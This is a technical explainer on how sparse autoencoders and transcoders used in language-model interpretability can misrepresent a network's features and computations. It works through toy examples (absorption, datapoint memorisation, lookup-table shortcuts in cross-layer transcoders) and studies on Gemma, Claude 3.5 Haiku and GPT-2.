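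The benchmark arguably guarantees some failure, since 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features and hedging is bound to follow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionary too narrow on purpose, because they think all SAEs on language models are too narrow and want methods that cope with this. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that models represent features as linear directions. The experiment shows that SAEs fail even when every feature is a linear direction, but it does not show that the hypothesis holds for real networks, which may add further problems, such as curved features, that the synthetic data leave out.

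### Matryoshka dictionaries

The most thoroughly tested SAE on this benchmark that targets absorption is also the one that matched the features best. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, consists of several dictionaries, each of which contains the previous one. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes the method, a 2025 paper with nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the first $m_i$ latents must reconstruct the input on their own for every $i$. Training adds up the losses:

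$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl(\lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_{m_i}\Bigr),$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents and $S_{m_i}$ their sparsity penalty.

In the A-and-B example, let the inner dictionary contain only the A latent and the outer one contain both. With the true code, the inner dictionary misses $b$ on 10% of inputs, for an error of 0.1. With the absorbed code, the A latent does not fire on those inputs, so the inner dictionary misses both features and its error is 0.2. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by $0.1\lambda$ at each of the two levels, but this total reduction is smaller than the added error of 0.1 as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

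The inner dictionary, however, is a narrow SAE, so it can reduce its error from 0.1 to 0.07 by tilting the A latent towards $b$, as the single-latent SAE did. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka training as exchanging absorption for hedging. Absorption adds a negative component of B to the A latent's encoder direction and hedging adds a positive one, so they tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner losses a smaller weight. In a synthetic example with one parent and three special cases, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE.

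In one experiment on Gemma-2-2b, researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs with five nested dictionaries, multiplying the loss weight by a constant factor at each step from a larger dictionary to the smaller one inside it. A factor of about 0.75 beat both the standard SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of concept removal. A second test, which should measure much the same ability as the first, favoured larger factors, and the researchers could not explain why. One weight per level can't suit every family of features, so some latents will still hedge and others will absorb.

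On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and the closest match with the true directions, despite explaining relatively little variance. Their advantage shrank at low L0, where many latents never fired. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

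The simpler remedies also have drawbacks. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but adds specific latents that can absorb more general features. A higher L0 reduces absorption and the mixing of correlated features, but it leaves more active latents to interpret on every input, and finding a good value currently requires training a series of SAEs. Raising L0 also doesn't make up for missing latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with 25 latents on 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and even at that L0 the latents contained parts of the features left out.

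### What a distorted latent still reveals

None of these distortions makes a latent meaningless, but each one limits what a researcher can infer from its activity. In the absorption example, the A latent fires only when A is present, but when it is inactive, the researcher can't tell whether A is absent without also looking at B. This is a minor problem for someone collecting examples of A, but a serious one for someone who is reassured when a deception latent is inactive, since the cases it misses may be specific kinds of deception that have their own latents.

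The whole code can contain information that no single latent does. In the false code, the sum of the two activations equals the value of A, which is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. Adding split latents recovers their feature in the same way, which is why probes that combine several latents can do better than any one of them. However, a researcher has to know which latents to add, and learning that generally takes labelled examples of A, which the researcher could have used to train an ordinary probe.

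A hedged latent is harder to repair. The latent pointing along $a + 0.3b$ fires on exactly the right inputs, but its activation is about 0.96 when A occurs alone and 1.25 when A and B occur together. A researcher comparing activation strengths would think that "short" starts with S more than "sand" does. If B could occur without A, the latent would also fire on B alone.

Interventions are riskier than detection because they use the decoder direction. Switching off the "short" latent also removes "starts with S", so the effect on spelling doesn't show that the network uses a word's meaning to spell it. Steering with a latent that contains many correlated features pushes the network towards all of them, and the negative components may point in directions that don't correspond to anything it represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with SAEs has often been disappointing,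 though they have not tested it.

All of this assumes that A and B are the network's own features. They are in synthetic data, by construction. In Gemma, the evidence for "starts with S" is good, because the answer changed with that direction and not with the rest of the "short" latent. But that evidence doesn't rule out another circuit that reads "short" as a single unit, spelling included, just as Bushnaq imagined some circuits reading "elephant" and others reading "size". The latent that writes $a + b$ would describe that circuit's input accurately.

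## How a transcoder can memorise inputs the model treats as ordinary

When an SAE merges "starts with S" into its latent for "short", it misdescribes what the activations contain. A transcoder describes a computation, and the same pressure to keep few latents active can make it reach the right answer by a step the network never takes. Olah shows this with a toy layer whose entire computation is known in advance.

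### The absolute-value layer

The layer takes a vector $x$ and returns the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate can do exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each coordinate has two neurons, one that responds when it is positive and one that responds when it is negative, and each neuron reads only one coordinate. In the training data, each coordinate is nonzero with a fixed probability, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained to predict $y$ from $x$ learns almost exactly these two units per coordinate.

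Olah then makes one change to the data. A certain fraction of the time, the input is the fixed vector $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The layer does nothing special with $p$, since three of its neurons fire just as they would on any other input with a 1 in their place. But the transcoder now learns an extra latent, which adds

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $s$ is a scale and $b$ a threshold. Olah calls it a datapoint feature, because it detects $p$ and writes out the whole answer for $p$.

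With $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which equals 1 on $p$, so the latent outputs exactly $p$ there. The table compares the latent with the true code on a few inputs whose other coordinates are all zero.

| First three coordinates | Layer's output | Active latents, true code | Output of the datapoint latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) |
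| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

On $p$, the datapoint latent replaces three latents with no error. But when the third coordinate falls from 1 to 0.5, the layer lowers only its third output, while the latent lowers all three. Anyone who read the transcoder as an explanation of the layer would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the third input.

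The training data contain very little evidence against this latent. It can fire on an ordinary input only if the first three coordinates are all nonzero and add up to more than 2. If each coordinate is nonzero a tenth of the time, that happens on about one ordinary input in 48,000. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the latent fires on $p$ about 2,500 times as often as on all other inputs combined. Test data with the same mixture would contain $p$ equally often, so low test error would not expose the latent either.

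### What happens to the ordinary latents

The datapoint latent doesn't make the code any sparser if the three ordinary latents still fire on $p$. Their outputs would also add up to $p$, so the total would be twice the correct output. The transcoder therefore has to keep those three latents off on this one input.

This happened in Olah's run with 5% repetition, a rate he chose so that memorisation would be marginal. The transcoder learned a datapoint latent, and the latents for the first three coordinates rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. For example, an encoder that computes $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$ instead of $x_1$ still gives 1 on $(1, 0, 0)$ and gives 0 on $p$. But it also gives 0.5 on $(0, -1, 0)$, where the first coordinate is zero and the latent should not fire.

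If all three latents rotate in this way, they and the datapoint latent together write $(0.75, 0.75, 0.5)$ on the input $(1, 1, 0.5)$. This is closer to the layer's output than what the datapoint latent writes alone, but the first two values are still wrong. Memorising $p$ has therefore also changed the latents that look like the layer's own neurons, so a researcher can't avoid the damage by setting aside the datapoint latent. These latents now have a gap at $p$, much like the gap that absorption leaves in "starts with S" at the word "short".

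### Why repetition and sparsity work together

For a transcoder to memorise an input that the network did not, the input must recur in the transcoder's training data, and training must reward sparse activations. Without a sparsity penalty, memorising $p$ would not improve the training loss, because the ordinary latents already reproduce it perfectly. Hedging needs no such penalty, because it lowers the reconstruction error.

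Olah varied the repetition rate and the strength of the penalty and found that their product controls how much the transcoder memorises. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Let $r$ be the fraction of training inputs that equal $p$ and $\lambda$ the cost of one active latent. Replacing three active latents with one saves $2\lambda$ each time $p$ occurs, or $2\lambda r$ on average. Let $C$ be the average cost on ordinary inputs of having rotated latents. Memorising pays when

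$$2\lambda r > (1 - r)\,C .$$

For small $r$ the right-hand side is close to $C$, so the result depends mainly on the product $\lambda r$. The calculation treats $C$ as constant, which is only approximately true, because a stronger penalty also changes the best compromise on ordinary inputs.

Olah's sparsity penalty applies tanh, a function that levels off at 1, to each activation. A latent therefore adds about the same amount to the penalty whether it fires moderately or strongly, which makes the penalty closer to a count of active latents. With the usual penalty on the sum of activations, his transcoders learned duplicate latents with their spare capacity and were generally messier. The usual penalty would still reward memorising $p$, though by less. If all decoder directions have length one, the total activation on $p$ is 3 for the true code and $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, for the datapoint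 latent.

### Recognising a datapoint latent

To measure memorisation, Olah takes the vector $c_i$ that latent $i$ contributes to the output on $p$ and asks how much of $p$ it explains beyond what a latent for a single coordinate would:

$$m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(c_i\cdot\hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\, c_i \cdot e_j\Bigr).$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length one and $e_j$ is the unit vector for coordinate $j$. An ordinary latent that writes $e_1$ scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.58 - 1) = 0$. The datapoint latent writes $p$ and scores $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$. A transcoder's total score is the sum of its latents' scores. Olah describes the measure as crude, and a latent for just two of the three coordinates would indeed get a small positive score.

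He also compares every latent with a library of units that the transcoder might be expected to learn, with two for each coordinate and one that memorises $p$. He records each unit's contributions to the output over a large sample of inputs, then fits each latent's contributions as a sparse combination of the library's, leaving a residual. Nearly every latent matched a single library unit when there was no repetition, and a match with the memorising unit appeared at 5% repetition.

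Neither method transfers directly to a language model, because both require the researcher to know the repeated input and the correct units beforehand. Another difficulty is that language models very probably memorise some of their training data, so a faithful transcoder should have a latent for each memorised passage. If a latent fires only on the opening of a common software licence, either the language model or the transcoder could have memorised that text, and the latent's list of activating examples would look the same in both cases.

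Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to have low confidence in all of its claims. The absolute-value layer has a neuron for every feature, so the experiment does not cover superposition, which he leaves for later. Penalising the difference between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's largely removed the datapoint latent. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists this penalty as a proposed remedy for memorisation in transcoders.

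### How much layer-by-layer matching prevents

An approximation trained only on a network's final output could replace the whole network with a table of prompts and answers. Transcoders have much less freedom, because during training each one takes the network's true activations as input. A transcoder in layer 5 that memorises an input can't skip to the answer the network reaches in layer 30.

Within a layer, the latents' contributions must add up to the right output on every training input. The sum $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$ and the single vector $p$ meet this constraint equally well on $p$. Only inputs near $p$ distinguish the two, and those are rare in the toy data. If the data included more of them, using the datapoint latent would increase the training loss more.

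In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) accept that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the network's. They hope that using varied training data and training the transcoder to match the MLP outputs at every layer make this less likely, and they check individual mechanisms afterwards by intervening on the network.

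Some evidence suggests that training a dictionary to imitate a layer's function pushes it towards the right units. In *Sparse Transformer*, transcoders recovered known directions better than SAEs did, and this also held at two other sparsity levels and for two other kinds of dictionary. The transcoder had the harder task, since an SAE receives its target as input. The researchers attribute the transcoder's advantage to having to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across inputs, although its match with the true directions was still far from perfect.

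### Repeated inputs in language models

A transcoder for a language model takes activation vectors as input, so an input repeats exactly only when the same vector recurs. This happens with the marker that opens every sequence, because no text comes before it and the language model computes the same activations for it each time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and discarded all of these markers because they made training unstable. The paper does not report any memorisation, and the language model may well handle the marker in a special way. Licence notices and cookie banners also recur, but usually after different text, which changes the vectors somewhat.

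No single passage is likely to make up 5% of the data, but memorising one saves more active latents than it does in the toy model. One published transcoder for Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski examine averages 47 active latents per token, so a datapoint latent could save up to about 46, whereas Olah's saved two. That would make memorisation worthwhile at lower repetition rates if it did about as much harm on ordinary inputs as in the toy model, but nobody has measured this.

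As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test for datapoint latents in a real language model's transcoder. Olah mentions that colleagues were working on how his ideas relate to real models, but his note does not include that work. One possible test would be to train two transcoders for the same network, one on data containing many copies of a passage the network never saw in training, and the other on the same data without the passage. The network's weights stay fixed, so a latent for the passage that appears only in the first transcoder could not reflect memorisation by the network.

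The closest evidence comes from common word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 pairs, such as "social security", from web text. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, they looked for the single transcoder latent and the single MLP neuron that best detected each pair, then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the pair. It did in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder latents and in almost none for the MLP neurons.

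This could mean that the transcoder has separated features which the network spreads over several neurons. Eight neurons together detect the pairs almost perfectly, as one would expect under superposition. Networks can also form single units of this kind. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many more neurons but runs only some of them on each token, has single neurons that pass the check for about 20% of the pairs. But the result also depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B detected the pairs about equally well, but one trained with a Matryoshka loss passed the check for 21.7% of them and an ordinary TopK one for only 2.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the pairs.

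Word-pair latents are less specific than datapoint features, because they fire on the same two words in many contexts. They show that transcoders readily assign latents to frequent combinations, but they don't show that the network and the transcoder would respond differently to a slightly altered combination.

### Addition by lookup table

Such combinations are easier to study in arithmetic, because a researcher can test a latent on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", and plotted each latent's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Early latents respond to a property of one number, such as ending in 6. What the team calls "lookup table" latents then respond to combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Later latents respond to a property of the sum, such as ending in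 5. A parallel pathway estimates the sum as roughly 92, and the model combines this estimate with the final digit to get 95.

The team needed the full plots to identify these latents. From text examples alone, they had wrongly concluded that the latent for 6 plus 9 detected sums ending in 5.

They also give a reason why some intermediate step has to exist. Before the nonlinearity, a latent's value $h(a, b)$ is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second plus a constant. It follows that

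$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

The latent's inputs before the nonlinearity for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If the latent fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, that total is positive, so it must also fire on 1+3 or 2+4. It therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The same restriction applies to the network's own neurons if each applies one nonlinearity to a sum of its inputs. It doesn't apply to the gated neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which multiply two values computed from the input. If one value is the sum minus 4 and the other is 6 minus the sum, the neuron's activation is positive only for sums between 4 and 6.

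Where the restriction holds, it shows that the network needs an intermediate step, but not that the step is a table. Other researchers, including Kantamneni and Tegmark, have found that language models represent numbers partly by their position on circles. Suppose the last digit $d$ is at an angle of $36d$ degrees. Adding 9 then rotates the position by 324 degrees, which moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540. This is the same position as 180 degrees, the angle for 5. The same rotation works for all ten starting digits. A table for last digits needs 55 entries, even if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter.

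In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the table "accurate in some sense" but highly inefficient, and say it misses key structure in the model. They estimate that a transcoder large enough to capture everything a model computes would need an astronomical number of latents and many more parameters than the model itself. Their alternative replaces each latent's fixed output vector with a small linear transformation, so an active unit can rotate its input. On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest versions had a lower error at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. This supports the claim that the table is inefficient, but a better fit doesn't prove that the network adds by rotation.

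The lookup latents are closer to a clumsy description than to a datapoint feature. The one for 6 plus 9 applies to at least 100 of the 10,000 sums, whatever the tens digits are, and gives the correct last digit for all of them. Interventions also support the pathway. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" latents, the lookup latents and the "ends in 5" latents weakened, while the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. The team warns against reading too much into this result, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas the same logic predicts 92.

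These interventions show that the network uses information about last digits, roughly where the CLT places it. They don't distinguish a table from a rotation, since reversing the "ends in 6" signal would disturb either one. The two mechanisms also give the same answer to every ordinary sum, but their results could differ if a researcher moved the network's representation of 6 part of the way towards 7. A rotation would move the result smoothly from 5 towards 6, but a table might have no entry that fires in between. If the network does use a rotation, the lookup latents are an unfaithful account of how it adds, even though they predict its answers.

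This defence may not apply to some addition latents. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that a few of the less important, roughly periodic ones only reflect the periodic way the network represents numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski judge a weaker group of addition latents in Llama 3.1 8B to be artefacts of training.

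## How a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps of a computation

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a decoder for every later layer, so a CLT can memorise an input and directly write an answer that the network reaches only many layers later. A single-layer transcoder can also memorise an input, but it can't write that later answer. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues argue that the usual training loss rewards skipping the intermediate steps. A CLT may therefore show a multi-step computation as a single step from input to output.

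### Building up one feature or computing several

Researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) so that one latent could represent a feature that several MLPs build together. If the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 each add a third of the "French" direction to the residual stream, separate transcoders for each layer will each learn a copy of that feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that these duplicates clutter the attribution graph, a diagram of how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

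Some evidence suggests that layers share features. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on an 18-layer model in which a crosscoder covering all layers reached a lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts, and per-layer transcoders did worse.

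Lange and colleagues distinguish this kind of build-up, which they call cross-layer superposition, from a multi-step circuit. In cross-layer superposition, consecutive layers act like one wide MLP, and none depends on what the others have added. In a multi-step circuit, one layer computes an intermediate quantity, and a later layer uses it to compute something else. The directions in which the layers write help to tell the two apart. If layer 3 writes almost perpendicular to layer 5, it isn't adding to layer 5's feature, though it may be supplying an input to that feature.

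A CLT latent that reads in layer 3 and writes to layers 3 and 5 looks the same in both cases.

### A two-step network with known weights

To find out whether a CLT respects this difference, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each of which is 1 (true) or −1 (false). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons,

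$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and layer 1 has one,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 when $a$ and $b$ are equal. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with inputs $c$ and $d$. The sum $e+f+g+h$ is therefore the number of true XORs, and $i$ is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

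On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, layer 0 computes $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1-1-1) = 0$, and likewise $g = 1$ and $h = 0$. Layer 1 then computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+0+1+0-1) = 1$.

Lange and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of both MLPs on all 16 possible inputs and standardised them so that errors in either layer counted equally. They trained CLTs with 32 latents per layer and various sparsity penalties. When the penalty was high enough, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly using about two active latents per input. Only eight of its latents ever fired, all of them in layer 0.

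The eight latents work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each writes all the intermediate values and the final value for that input. Each of the other four detects that one XOR is false and cancels the corresponding intermediate values. Latents of both kinds can fire when the expression is false, but then their contributions to $i$ cancel out.

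Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the two steps separate. The layer-1 encoder had nonzero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its latents fired only when the expression was true.

| On the input (1, −1, 1, −1) | Network | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 0 | $e = g = 1$ | $e = g = 1$ | $e = g = 1$ |
| Output of layer 1 | $i = 1$ | $i = 1$ | $i = 1$ |
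| What writes $i$ | a layer-1 neuron | layer 1's transcoder | a layer-0 latent |
| What $i$ depends on directly | $e, f, g, h$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $a, b, c, d$ |

Suppose a researcher erases $e$ before layer 1. The network then computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0+0+1+0-1) = 0$. In the CLT, $i$ depends only on the original inputs, so it would stay at 1. The CLT gives the right value of $i$ on all 16 inputs but misrepresents how the network computes it.

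A single layer can replace two because the inputs contain all the information needed to compute $i$. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ equals 1 on $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Four such units, one for each input that makes $i$ true, compute $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

### Why the shortcut costs less

A CLT pays for its sparsity penalty mostly by the latent and not by the decoder. Ameisen and colleagues train theirs with the penalty

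$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\bigr),$$

where $z_i^\ell$ is the activation of latent $i$ in layer $\ell$, $c$ is a constant, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of that latent end to end into one long vector. If a latent writes to $N$ layers with decoder vectors of length $r$, the length of the joined vector is

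$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}.$$

Adding the lengths separately would give $rN$, the same total as for $N$ latents with one decoder each at the same activation. A latent that writes to 25 layers has a joined length of $5r$, while 25 separate latents have a total length of $25r$.

The same arithmetic applies to the toy network. The next table compares three ways of representing $(1,-1,1,-1)$, ignoring the standardisation and the tanh. Every active latent has an activation of 1.

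| Active latents | Number active | Cost with joined norm | Cost with separate norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each for $e$, $g$ and $i$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One for $e$ and $g$ together, one for $i$ | 2 | $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$ | 2.41 |
| One in layer 0 that writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ | 1 | $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ | 2.41 |

Using a separate norm for each layer removes the reduction in penalty for writing to another layer, but one latent that skips the step then has the same penalty as two latents that show it. Merging $e$ and $g$ also still reduces the penalty, because both belong to the same layer.

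The tanh further reduces the extra penalty for additional decoders, because it levels off. If the quantity inside it is 2, the penalty is about 0.96. A second decoder of the same length raises the quantity to $2\sqrt2$ and the penalty to about 0.99, whereas firing another latent of the original size would add another 0.96.

TopK dictionaries limit only how many latents may be active, so a latent isn't penalised for having additional decoders. One version may even favour latents with more decoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the latents of all layers and keeps those with the highest scores, where a latent's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vector. Writing to more layers makes that vector longer, so the latent is more likely to be kept.

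The sparsity penalty counts only the latents that fire, so a large lookup table can be as sparse as a small one until the dictionary runs out of latents. That limit should discourage some shortcuts, because a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one. If we extend the toy problem to $n$ pairs of inputs, the two-step network needs $2n+1$ neurons, while a lookup table with one latent for every way of making the expression true needs $2^n$ latents. For two pairs, that is five neurons against four latents. For 15 pairs, it is 31 neurons against 32,768 latents, which would fill an entire layer of the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be impossible in larger problems and that a network with 16 possible inputs may not be representative.

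### Where language-model CLTs put their latents

If shortcuts incur little sparsity penalty, CLTs for language models should have more active latents in early layers, which can write to many others, and fewer in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 latents per layer and a target of about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. The CLT's L0 in layer 0 was often more than three times that in later layers, and the last layers used very few latents. The per-layer transcoders had similar L0 across layers, even though the team trained them jointly on the sum of their losses. The activations alone are therefore unlikely to explain the CLT's uneven pattern.

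By contrast, the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base have the most active latents in the middle layers. One CLT had 360 active latents per token to distribute freely over 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. The number peaked at 14.36 in layer 16 and fell to 0.90 in the last layer. A CLT trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed budget also peaked in layer 16. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this mostly to the middle layers being the hardest to reconstruct. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its reconstruction error when latents were split equally.

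Early layers still received more latents than their low error would suggest, including 13.8 in layer 3. Late layers received few even where the error under an equal split was around 25%. Zhuo and colleagues explain both results by saying that early latents can write to later layers, citing Lange and colleagues. The strong peak in layer 0 may therefore be specific to the GPT-2 experiment, but both models have few latents in late layers.

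Neither pattern proves that a CLT skips steps. If layers 3, 4 and 5 really build up one feature together, a correct CLT will also have an extra latent in layer 3 and fewer latents in layers 4 and 5. The L0 profile shows that CLTs use their later decoders, as they were designed to.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT and with the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. Their 60 prompts (one of their figure captions gives 45) were an equal mix of memorised texts, prompts written for the purpose, and sentences from the web. For each layer, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token from that layer and all earlier ones. The total grew roughly linearly with depth with the per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

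This difference is much larger than the one in L0, and a reader who doubted other parts of the work found it compelling. Some of it comes from how researchers draw the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues note that an edge from a cross-layer latent combines its effects through every layer it writes to. If a latent reads in layer 1 and writes to layer 20, the whole effect appears at layer 1 in the graph, whether or not the latent has skipped a step. Different groups also trained the two dictionaries, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference. The curves show that the CLT moves the explanation to the earliest layers, but researchers would need to find a specific missing feature to show that it moves the explanation too far.

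### The missing verbs in the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues looked for such a feature in a text that Gemma 2 2B has memorised, the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders have two important groups of latents in late layers at the word "or". One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" and "install". Together they bring the probability of "sell" close to 100%.

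This suggests that the model uses general grammar even in a memorised passage, with a small correction that supplies the right verb. The CLT's graph also has a latent that promotes "sell", along with one that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which identify single tokens or fire almost all the time. The team found no counterpart to the verb-list latents in the CLT's graph. Anyone who had only the CLT would probably conclude that the model looks up the licence word by word.

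If the verb-list latents fired only on the licence, they could be part of a single memorised response, and the omission would be defensible. To check whether they fired elsewhere, the team had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without them. The latents fired in the expected place on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. The team then steered the model by adding the latents' directions with a strength of −0.7, which changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same intervention moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

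One commenter wrote that this might only show that the CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the team's point was that CLTs miss features in the middle of a computation, and that the training loss encourages this. But one missing latent can't establish that the loss is the cause, since dictionaries miss features for other reasons too. Lange said the team was working on more cases. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version describes the language-model evidence as preliminary and claims only that the two kinds of transcoder "sometimes" imply sharply different interpretations.

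Another result doesn't fit the theory well. Lange mentions that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, though these should be the simplest, and that the team couldn't yet explain why. If CLTs turn computations into lookup tables, they should do best on text that the network itself may have stored that way.

### Missing steps or invented ones

The licence experiment compares two approximations, and either could be wrong. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might recite the licence from a shallow lookup table. In that case the CLT would be right, and the step with the verb list would be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. Olah showed with the absolute-value layer that a transcoder for a single layer can also take steps that the layer does not.

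Even in the XOR network, the loss doesn't guarantee that per-layer transcoders will keep both steps. The residual stream that layer 1 reads contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as well as the intermediate values, so a layer-1 transcoder could also have used the four-unit table, though it would have needed four latents instead of one. In larger networks, the simplest solution available to a transcoder won't always match the network's own computation.

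The steering test gives some support to the verb-list latents, because changing them has a sensible grammatical effect on a text the model can't have memorised. But they are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, counting from 0, so one is in the last layer. A direction this close to the output can change the tense of the next word simply by raising the scores of some words and lowering those of others. The effect therefore shows that the model's output depends on these directions, but not that the model first detects a list of verbs and then uses that to predict "sell".

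A stronger test would remove whatever makes the latents fire, such as the information that the earlier words are present-tense verbs, and leave the model's other information about the licence intact. This should reduce the lead of "sell" over "selling" if the model uses the verb list, but have little effect if the model retrieves the text from a table.

### Whether it matters when the outputs agree

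Another reader accepted the toy result but asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give very different outputs, and suggested trying values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ other than 1 and −1. This reader cared about faithfulness only to the extent that a lack of it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Lange liked the suggestion and agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data. But he considered faithfulness the stronger requirement, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

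The XOR network itself contains an example. Consider a CLT whose layer 0 has one latent each for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, plus the four units that compute $i$ directly. Its layer 1 is empty, so it skips the second step completely. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, $i$ can be positive only when both $|a-b|$ and $|c-d|$ exceed 1, and then

$$i = (|a-b|-1) + (|c-d|-1) - 1 = |a-b| + |c-d| - 3.$$

Exactly one of the four units computes this value, and the other three stay at 0, so the CLT agrees with the network on every fractional input in that range, as well as on the 16 original ones. The two disagree only on inputs outside the range, such as $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$, where the network has $e = 2$ and $i = 1$ but all four units give 0.

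This CLT is built by hand, and the trained one, which relies on cancellation between latents, may well fail sooner. But the example shows that the reader's proposed test could miss a skipped step. Erasing $e$ reveals the skipped step, even on one of the 16 training inputs.

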